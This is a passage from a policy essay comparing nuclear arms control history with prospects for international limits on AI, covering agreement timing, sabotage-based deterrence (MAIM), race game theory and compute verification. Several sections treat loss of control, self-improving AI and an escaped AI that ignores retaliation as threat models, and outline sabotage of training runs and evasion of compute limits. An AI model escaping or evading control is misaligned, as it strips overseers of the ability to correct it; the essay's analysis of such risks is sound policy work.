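| Baruch Plan presented, June 1946 (no agreement) | 10 months after Hiroshima | 1 | 9 | 0 |
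| Test moratorium, November 1958 | 4 years 8 months after Bravo | 13 | 7,300 | 900 |
| Hotline, June 1963 | 8 months after Cuba | 18 | 28,100 | 4,200 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 months after Cuba | 18 | 28,100 | 4,200 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 3 years 8 months after China's first test | 23 | 29,600 | 9,400 |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, May 1972 | 9 years 7 months after Cuba | 27 | 26,500 | 14,500 |

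The time from shock to agreement depends on which event counts as the shock. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, took more than nine years if measured from the Bravo test rather than the Cuban missile crisis.

The first agreement to eliminate a whole class of missiles came in 1987, and the first to cut long-range weapons substantially came in 1991. Arsenals grew during the delay, from about nine bombs when negotiators met in 1946 to about 41,000 American and Soviet warheads by 1972.

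### What is still in force

Several of these limits no longer apply. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the 1987 missile treaty ended in 2019. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida, 2025) noted that by March 2025 Washington and Moscow had broken, left or suspended all but one of their arms control agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting the size of the two largest arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired in February 2026.

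The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit remain in force, as do the hotline and a 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but it has never taken effect because several countries, including the United States, have not ratified it.

The nuclear agreements still in force restrict other countries, forbid things the major powers no longer much want to do, or help prevent accidents. The limits that kept the two main rivals from building more of their most valued weapons are no longer in force, although those weapons are as dangerous as ever.

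### Whether the danger had to be visible

On one reading of this history, leaders had to see the danger before they would act. Every agreement came after Hiroshima, and in 1963 the Soviet Union accepted a test ban that it had refused before the Cuban missile crisis. But the evidence from before Hiroshima is limited to one serious attempt to start negotiations, by Bohr, which Roosevelt and Churchill turned down without asking Stalin. That supports the claim that leaders don't like to negotiate early, though it doesn't show much about whether an early negotiation would have worked.

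On a second reading, visible danger helped but was not enough. The evidence for this reading is stronger. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already made the danger plain, yet the talks of 1946 failed. Kissinger and Allison emphasise that both sides later realised neither could attack without being destroyed in return, and that limits emerged where each side could check what the other was doing.

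Mutual vulnerability seems to have mattered more than equal numbers. In 1963 the Americans still had nearly seven times as many warheads as the Soviets but could no longer expect to escape retaliation. Rough parity was important for SALT I, which fixed the size of the missile forces. The hotline and the test ban did not require it, because neither took away the stronger side's advantage.

The 1963 test ban also avoided both of the problems that sank the 1946 Baruch Plan. Neither side had to disarm first or let inspectors in. Its negotiators managed this by aiming to stop nuclear tests in the open air, a much smaller goal than abolishing the bomb, which the Baruch Plan had sought.

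The third reading, that leaders missed real chances to agree earlier, is more plausible for some years than for others. The case for 1946 is weak, because Stalin was already rushing to build a bomb and Gromyko, who took part in the talks, believed Stalin would not have stopped. Bohr's and Stimson's proposals are harder to judge. They might have reduced Stalin's suspicion, but he had good reasons to want the bomb whatever the Americans said, and Stimson had no way to check whether Stalin was keeping his word.

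The proposal not to test hydrogen bombs is the best candidate for a limit that could have been agreed before the weapon existed. It had the features that made the test ban possible a decade later. Each side could detect a violation from outside, and neither had a hydrogen bomb to give up. Kissinger and Allison write that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor would use against it. The hydrogen bomb fits their claim, and Stalin might well have refused an agreement or used it to catch up. But Truman's government never offered one, though an offer would have delayed the American programme by a few months at most.

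## How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Most nuclear limits came only after the danger was visible and each superpower could destroy the other. AI may never meet either condition in the same way. How useful the nuclear record is for predicting limits on AI depends on how similar the two technologies are.

Many people assume that AI closely resembles nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

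### Who defends the comparison and who rejects it

Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate SALT I, and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as significant as the similarities, but that nuclear lessons were still "the best guidance available". They were impressed that enemies had found common interests while racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

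They also thought that some proposals for AI repeated failed nuclear ones. They cited the six-month pause, Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI and a plan for a global controlling body, and argued that each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. That is a fair objection to a world authority like the one Baruch proposed, but a poor one to a six-month pause, since the nuclear powers stopped testing for 34 months from 1958 without giving up any sovereignty.

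McNamara (2024), at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, also gave the comparison qualified support in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. He thought a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty might stigmatize the most dangerous uses of AI, as that treaty had stigmatized acquiring nuclear weapons. But he noted that private industry leads AI development, that AI is much easier to copy than a bomb, and that it affects so much of society that governments would struggle to agree on which dangers to tackle first.

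Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, choose the nuclear case because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers making verifiable agreements. They add that AI researchers already know the concepts. This familiarity makes the comparison convenient but is not evidence that it fits AI.

Gibbons accepts one resemblance. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it. She quotes a Foreign Affairs essay by Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, nuclear policy specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to publicly releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

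*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology.

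Defenders and critics of the nuclear comparison list many of the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons. They disagree mainly about whether the comparison's lessons still apply despite those differences, and the answer varies from one difference to the next.

### No equivalent of Hiroshima

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the atomic bomb's existence obvious. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the arrival of superintelligence will probably be less obvious. Even in 1949, the United States learned of the first Soviet test only because weather aircraft with paper filters had collected radioactive particles, and some senior officials still did not want to believe it. There will be no comparable way to detect an AI system that has begun to improve itself. Governments may only gradually, and after much argument, accept that superintelligence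 exists.

Rendall and colleagues expect that leaders with no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. If leaders need a shock before they will negotiate, this difference from the nuclear case makes a late agreement more likely than an early one. They might never reach an agreement, because the first indisputable sign of the threat could be an irreversible loss of control.

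Gradual signs also have an advantage, because governments can respond to a small harm before a large one occurs. Fallout was a gradual danger, but a treaty still took more than nine years. Scientists could also measure fallout much more easily than they can measure whether an AI system is likely to escape control.

### A weapon that may turn on its builder

A government that built atomic bombs could expect them to harm only its enemies, at least until those enemies had bombs too. But the Manhattan Project's scientists worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the actual risk below that. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 per cent or higher risk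 of losing control, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, rather than fall behind.

Developers may lose control of their own AI, and this difference from nuclear weapons favours an early agreement. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union would each have had to give up a weapon they wanted. A government that expected its own AI to escape control would lose little by stopping, and would have much less reason to cheat. It would also not need to catch up with its rival before agreeing to stop.

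But both governments have to believe in the danger. A government that expects to keep control of superintelligence will see it as just a better weapon. Evidence about whether developers can control their systems could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than evidence of the systems' power, which might only make governments want them more.

### Companies with customers and investors

Truman could have stopped American bomb production with an order, because the government owned the programme and was its only customer. A president who agreed with China to limit AI would have to impose the limit on companies with investors, lobbyists and hundreds of millions of users. Kissinger and Allison expected competing companies to give too little weight to the national interest. McNamara adds that the experts who could advise governments are closer to commercial interests than were the nuclear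 scientists on government programmes.

Private development thus makes an international agreement harder to reach, and waiting probably makes it harder still, because more people come to depend on AI for their work and savings. But private development makes early national rules easier, because a government can regulate its own companies without a rival's permission, whereas a national limit on bombs would have been unilateral disarmament. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

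### Whether the winner keeps its advantage

The superpowers eventually limited their missiles because neither could win a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence might instead give one country a "strategic monopoly", an advantage complete enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment examine how AI might make this possible by finding all of a country's nuclear weapons so that an enemy could destroy them at once, disabling the networks that control them, or greatly improving missile defences.

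*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why this would matter. Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike. Let *π* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of acting. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

[*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*] / *π*.

Reliable retaliation makes it sensible to wait. Suppose an attacker loses 10 units by striking, whether or not the strike succeeds, and another 1,000 to retaliation if it fails. If the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 to justify it. If the chance of success falls to 10 per cent, the prize must be worth more than 9,100.

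In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the loser cannot retaliate and ends up with almost nothing. Waiting also does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because the rival may cause one anyway. Fear of catastrophe therefore no longer restrains either country. This result depends on the inevitability argument, which the model assumes. If one country's restraint made the other more willing to wait, or slowed it down by giving it less to copy, waiting would reduce the danger and fear could restrain both.

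The winner's advantage is also far from certain to last. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. The Modern War Institute essay points out that AI could help hide submarines and missiles as well as find them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not turn that monopoly into lasting dominance. But superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, could help design the next weapon.

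If any lead in AI is temporary, countries may reach an agreement late, much as the superpowers did, after finding that none of them can stay ahead. But if a lead is permanent, countries can only negotiate as equals before one of them gains it, because the winner will have no need to bargain afterwards. Believing that a lead would be permanent therefore makes an early agreement more valuable, but it also makes racing more tempting.

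### Negotiating while the technology changes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, about 25 years after the first bombs. Despite what they wrote about nuclear limits, Kissinger and Allison wanted limits on AI before countries built it into their security systems. They thought AI was advancing too quickly for lengthy negotiations.

A limit on training compute would become looser during negotiations if algorithms kept improving. Suppose governments took four years and eight months to agree on a chosen limit, as long as they took to stop nuclear tests after Bravo. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate in MIRI's draft treaty, the limit would by then permit models that would originally have needed about 170 times as much compute. After nine months, the time from the Cuban missile crisis to the test ban, it would permit models that would originally have needed more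 than twice as much.

Rapid change is therefore a reason to avoid a late, detailed treaty. An early agreement would need a way to update its limits, such as the standing committee of experts that Bohr proposed in 1945. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that governments are ready for formal limits, because governments are still working out what they want from AI. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which countries share information and cooperate to reduce risks without agreeing to limits.

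AI's effects may spread more slowly than its capabilities grow. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries took years or decades to absorb general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Slow adoption might give governments more time to prevent one country from dominating the rest, but it would not help much with loss of control, which could begin inside a single company before anyone else had used the system.

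### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the nuclear comparison more directly than most. They think states can deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A rival that built superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would have good reason to stop the project in either case, and a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to start.

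An attacker could begin by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage it, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail. Training runs often go wrong without sabotage, so the victim might not notice. If that did not work, the attacker could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Developers could not easily protect a data centre by burying it, because construction might take three to five times as long and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

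Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not they recognise it. To keep it stable, they propose that governments tell one another how they might escalate, put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent because it kept each superpower exposed to the other's missiles. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only serving customers.

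They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think China would attack it rather than submit to it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* likewise argues that if superintelligence is as decisive as supporters of a race believe, China would rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence.

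If MAIM worked, governments would get early restraint without a disaster, a treaty or much trust. Its proponents expect the standoff to encourage better verification and eventually to end.

### Whether the threats would work

Nuclear retaliation responds to an unmistakable attack. Sabotage of an AI project would have to come earlier, based on intelligence about progress that even the project's developers find hard to judge. In August, Anthropic was unsure whether AI had doubled the speed of its own research, which it knows far better than a foreign spy would. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence requires red lines that states can monitor and have clearly communicated, and the ability and will to act when someone crosses them.

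The same paper notes that AI projects would also have to hold their security within a narrow range, tight enough to keep their models from terrorists but loose enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. Each security improvement that protects the American lead from theft would also make MAIM less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this conflict and advise companies not to aim for protection against superpowers.

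In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but they warn that better defences could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible. That would leave only the threat of missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. They think an attack would be much likelier if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. If so, MAIM still has the timing problem, because the most serious threats become believable only once the danger is obvious.

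The nuclear record is not encouraging either. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with, and China tested one in 1964. They also cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching.

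A country that starts a nuclear war risks destruction, whereas one that defies MAIM risks losing a data centre and some months of work. It might reasonably try again, and its rivals would have to keep sabotaging its projects, risking war each time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also argues that an AI system that had already escaped might not respond to threats of retaliation. MAIM could probably delay some large projects, but it looks like an unreliable substitute for an agreement.

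### What carries over from the nuclear case

Rivals can still cooperate against dangers that threaten them both. Kissinger and Allison note that Washington and Moscow told each other how they guarded their weapons, because a theft in either country endangered the other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials. A ban on helping terrorists make biological weapons, which Amodei lists among the easy agreements, would rest on the same kind of shared interest. But the United States and China would have to act before developers released the dangerous models, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

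AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a scarce physical ingredient that governments can control. McNamara compares tracking AI chips to tracking uranium and plutonium. The comparison holds best for training large models, which takes enormous numbers of chips, and worst for copying a finished model.

He also revives a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary step and keeps trying to persuade the others to respond in kind. He thought the European Union was most likely to go first, because it cares less about military advantage in AI and is already behind. But because the EU has little to hold back, a first step by the United States or China would matter much more. Altman promised embedded evaluators hours after Amodei did, which suggests that companies can respond to one another in this way, at least when the step requires little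 of them.

Nuclear negotiators also benefited from work that scientists finished before governments were ready to agree, such as the 1958 study of how to detect tests. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and advises AI researchers to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. This advice suits AI particularly well, because a shock might make governments willing to negotiate, but only for a few months, and they could not use that time if they still had to invent ways to check one another.

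## Whether a race rules out early agreements

If governments limit AI before any disaster, the agreement will last only while each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that is likely. One small game explains much of the disagreement over whether limits have to wait for a shock.

### Two states and a shared risk

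Suppose two states each decide whether to limit AI or to race, with invented payoffs that first leave catastrophes aside. Each state gets 3 if both limit AI. Each gets 2 if both race, because they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. A state that races alone gets 5, and its rival gets 1. A catastrophe subtracts 20 from each state's payoff, whoever causes it, and can happen only if at least one state races.

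The risk of catastrophe might be 5 per cent if one state races and 8 per cent if both do, or 12 and 15 per cent respectively. The table gives a state's average result in each case. At the lower risks, for example, a state that races alone gets 4 on average, which is 5 minus an expected loss of 1 (a 5 per cent chance of losing 20).

| What the state and its rival do | No catastrophe | Risks of 5% and 8% | Risks of 12% and 15% |
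|---|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The state races, its rival limits | 5 | 4 | 2.6 |
| The state limits, its rival races | 1 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.4 | −1 |

At the lower risks, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival limits, and 0.4 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.4 each, although each would get 3 if both limited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a mere promise to limit would not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

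At the higher risks, a state does better by limiting if its rival does, getting 3 instead of 2.6. Mutual limits therefore hold once each state trusts the other. Mutual racing also holds, because if the rival races anyway, most of the danger is already there, and a state that limits alone gets −1.4 instead of −1. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both states prefer mutual limits, but each will limit only if it is confident enough that the other will, which with these numbers means more than 50 per cent sure.

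Greater fear does not necessarily make a state stop unilaterally. In this game, a state would do so only if the risk when only one state raced were above 10 per cent and its own racing added more than five percentage points to the risk from its rival. A government that thought its rival already had a 96 per cent chance of destroying the world could add at most four points, so it would still race, but it would also have strong reason to want an agreement.

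### What a shock would change

Governments act on what they believe the risk to be. If the true risks were 12 and 15 per cent but leaders thought they were 5 and 8, an incident that corrected their mistake would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. This is a good argument for the timing claim, because a concrete threat could make governments keep an agreement they would previously have broken.

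But the incident would have to convince both governments. If it convinced only one, the other would still race, and the convinced government would expect this and race too. Even if both were convinced, they could fail to limit AI because neither knew what the other believed. If each thought there was only a 40 per cent chance that the other had taken the incident seriously, both would race. A disaster that everyone sees therefore helps governments reach an agreement more than a secret intelligence report does. A joint scientific assessment might have some of the same effect without a disaster.

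A shock can also make racing more attractive. Suppose an incident convinces both governments that the risks are 12 and 15 per cent, but also that AI is so powerful that racing alone is worth 8 before any catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 5.6 on average, and both governments again face a prisoner's dilemma.

Good verification can partly replace fear as a reason to keep an agreement. At the lower risks, a state that secretly breaks an agreement expects a payoff of 4, but only 0.4 if inspectors catch it early enough for its rival to start racing too. Once the chance of catching it is above about 28 per cent, cheating is worth less than 3 on average, so limits hold even though neither government is very frightened. An early agreement is therefore possible in theory, but it depends more on verification than one that follows a scare.

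### More competitors and more knowledge

In the two-state game, the risk from racing is fixed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which each team also chooses how careful to be. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
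- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first, where *c* is the team's capability and *s* is its level of precaution, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

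Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More teams mean less safety. By taking slightly fewer precautions, a team raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk of disaster matters to the team only when it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often.

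Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. The next table applies their formulas with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With enmity at 1, a leader 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while a leader a full point ahead can be completely safe. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take desperate risks. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has less reason to do so because it can't tell that it is weak or that a rival is close.

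However, extra competitors can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

This model supports part of Amodei's case for keeping a lead, since a leader that is well ahead can be careful without losing its position. It also supports the complaint that every new laboratory makes the race worse. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. In the five-team race where no team has any information, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

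Armstrong and colleagues' result about knowledge complicates the case for more transparency. Public rankings already tell AI companies roughly how close their rivals are, and international monitoring could tell governments the same. If monitoring came without limits on AI development, it might frighten the leading developer into cutting corners on safety. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The model leaves out safety research, which could let a team become safer without slowing down. It is therefore better evidence about what makes races dangerous than about how dangerous the AI race is.

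### Why countries refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries rarely limit their weapons partly because they don't want to open themselves to inspection. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, which could help an enemy attack or win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a country that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go wherever they liked.

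Any agreement therefore needs checks that reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the side doing the checking would rather use what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes catching cheating requires more openness than a country can safely allow, and then no agreement will work.

Coe and Vaynman prove that in their model, if inspections exposed no other secrets, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the side that feared cheating would detect it at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. It would lose nothing by agreeing, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This challenges the view that countries never give up a valuable weapon.

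Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors anyway, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. The inspectors needed to see some of the palaces where Saddam lived, and the office that was responsible for hiding weapons also protected him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

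Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch, so limits on them could be checked without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch between civilian and military planes, so limits on air forces would have required inspections inside the factories. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

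Inspections can sometimes be designed to check compliance without exposing secrets. In the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty, American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later devised a sensor for a factory exit that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

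### What inspectors would learn from a data centre

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare all their large training runs and let the other monitor them. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so they are easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. But the same cluster of chips might serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn which sites do secret work, how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

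Daley thinks these problems could reinforce one another. Governments that fear spying restrict what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. Better AI could make this worse, because it would help monitors deduce secrets from harmless-looking records, including old ones. He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country verify the information they collect. He does not know whether such a system could withstand a hostile state.

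Vaynman and Volpe (2023) are more pessimistic in *Dual Use Deception*. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Countries almost never reached agreements on technologies that were in use everywhere and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as cyber weapons and drones. They expect AI to fall into this "dead zone", and suggest restricting what countries do with it instead of what they possess.

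Their argument is strong against limits on military AI, because inspectors might have to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose. A cap on the size of training runs avoids that difficulty because it applies to civilian and military models alike. Inspectors would only have to measure how much computing a developer had done, although they could still see secrets while doing so. Restricting behaviour alone would not help much with loss of control, since governments could respond only after the harm had begun.

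### Which checks are ready

The simplest way to verify an agreement is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, but that most other methods needed years of research. Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware-based methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the most useful ones for a treaty were the least developed. The table combines these assessments with those of Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who compared eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*.

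| Method | How ready it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in known data centres | Possible now | Inspectors may see military and commercial secrets |
| Satellite images | Reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Monitoring electricity use | Possible now as a rough check | Other heavy computing uses power in similar ways |
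| Restricting data links between groups of chips | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology | Needs physical access to the chips |
| Repeating part of a developer's declared work to check it | Needs a data centre that both countries trust | Building one may be very hard |
| Meters inside the chips | 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread | A government might tamper with them |

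Restricting the data links between chips would hinder large training runs more than everyday use, because training requires large numbers of chips to exchange data constantly. For example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

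*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the link that connects a data centre to the outside world, instead of from every chip. Somebody would still have to work out whether this raw evidence matched the developer's account.

The checks governments could use now tend to expose the most secrets, while those designed to protect secrets are mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology if governments want an agreement badly enough. But Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that governments will be reluctant to grant that access, especially to their main rival. Developing less intrusive methods could therefore make an early agreement much more likely, even if no leader changed their mind about the danger.

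Finding hidden chips is a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control the chips they know about, by cutting off the power if necessary, and could track new chips because few companies make them. Older chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Its search covered only large sites, so governments with spies and legal powers should find many more.

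Satellites would not be enough to enforce MIRI's draft treaty, which bans keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents outside a monitored facility. A 10-megawatt site can hold about 10,000 H100s. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, as in the earlier calculation, they could reach the draft's upper limit for a training run in a little over a day. A country could also cheat by splitting the work among several small sites. Below the size that satellites can reliably detect, inspectors would have to depend on sales records, whistleblowers and spies.

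### Why it might be easier to agree early

Governments may find an equal limit easier to accept while none of them knows who would win a race. Suppose that when both states race in the two-state game, one wins and gets 5 while the other gets −1, so the average is still 2. At the lower risks, a state that does not know whether it would win expects 0.4 from a race, so it prefers the 3 it would get from mutual limits, provided that good checks prevent cheating. Once a state is sure of winning, it expects 3.4 from the race and rejects the limits.

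Daley makes a similar point about monitoring. Two governments might both value early warning of each other's progress if neither expected a small lead to last, but a leader that expected to stay ahead permanently would have little reason to reveal anything.

Even a likely winner can prefer an agreement if it thinks the race is dangerous enough. At the higher risks, it expects only 2 from the race, compared with 3 from an agreement. An agreement is therefore hardest to reach when one state is confident of winning but does not believe the danger is great, which closely describes the position of Trump and Sacks. The likely loser could also offer a concession, since it would gain far more from limits than the likely winner would give up. At the lower risks, any concession worth more than 0.4 to the likely winner would be enough, such as a limit that let it keep part of its lead.

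Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, found that arms control is also more feasible when only a few countries have the weapon. At present, few countries can build frontier AI and very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if algorithms keep improving, more countries and groups will acquire the means to break an agreement. A later agreement would also leave governments with more old chips to look for, since any chip sold before it begins might have been hidden.

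But waiting would improve the tools for verifying an agreement. If chip designers had started in April 2026, when Ansari published, meters inside chips might be common between late 2031 and 2034. An agreement signed then could be less intrusive than one signed now, but it would have to cover more chips and probably more countries. Hardware checks are practical because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari warns that this concentration might not last much longer than it takes to develop the checks.

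An early limit is also harder to write well. Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments may not want to give up a weapon before they know how useful it is, and may not understand how terrible it is until somebody uses it. They may also misjudge how it will develop. A limit on training could miss the danger if developers made models more capable by giving them more computing power to answer questions, as they already do with reasoning models.

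A chance to negotiate may also come without a new danger. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political changes inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead to arms control because they make its rivals less certain what it will do. Rivals that had relied on an informal understanding may then want a formal agreement with light monitoring, while those that had expected deception may risk an agreement with strict checks. If Vaynman is right, a change of government in Washington or Beijing could create an opening before any AI disaster does.

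### Limits set before a disaster

Governments have sometimes restricted weapons, or barred them from whole regions, before the danger was plain. In December 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and let each of the twelve inspect the others' stations at any time. In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on how many inspections to allow for underground nuclear tests. Inspections in Antarctica carried less risk, because research stations there held few military secrets and hardly anyone needed to fight there.

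The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that the bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the Moon succeeded because the rules were clear and the places had little military value. The treaty did not restrict spy satellites or long-range missiles, because the superpowers wanted them. In 1969 the Soviet Union began deploying a missile whose warhead would travel partway around the Earth. The United States did not consider this a violation because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may become harder to maintain if orbital weapons become more useful. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

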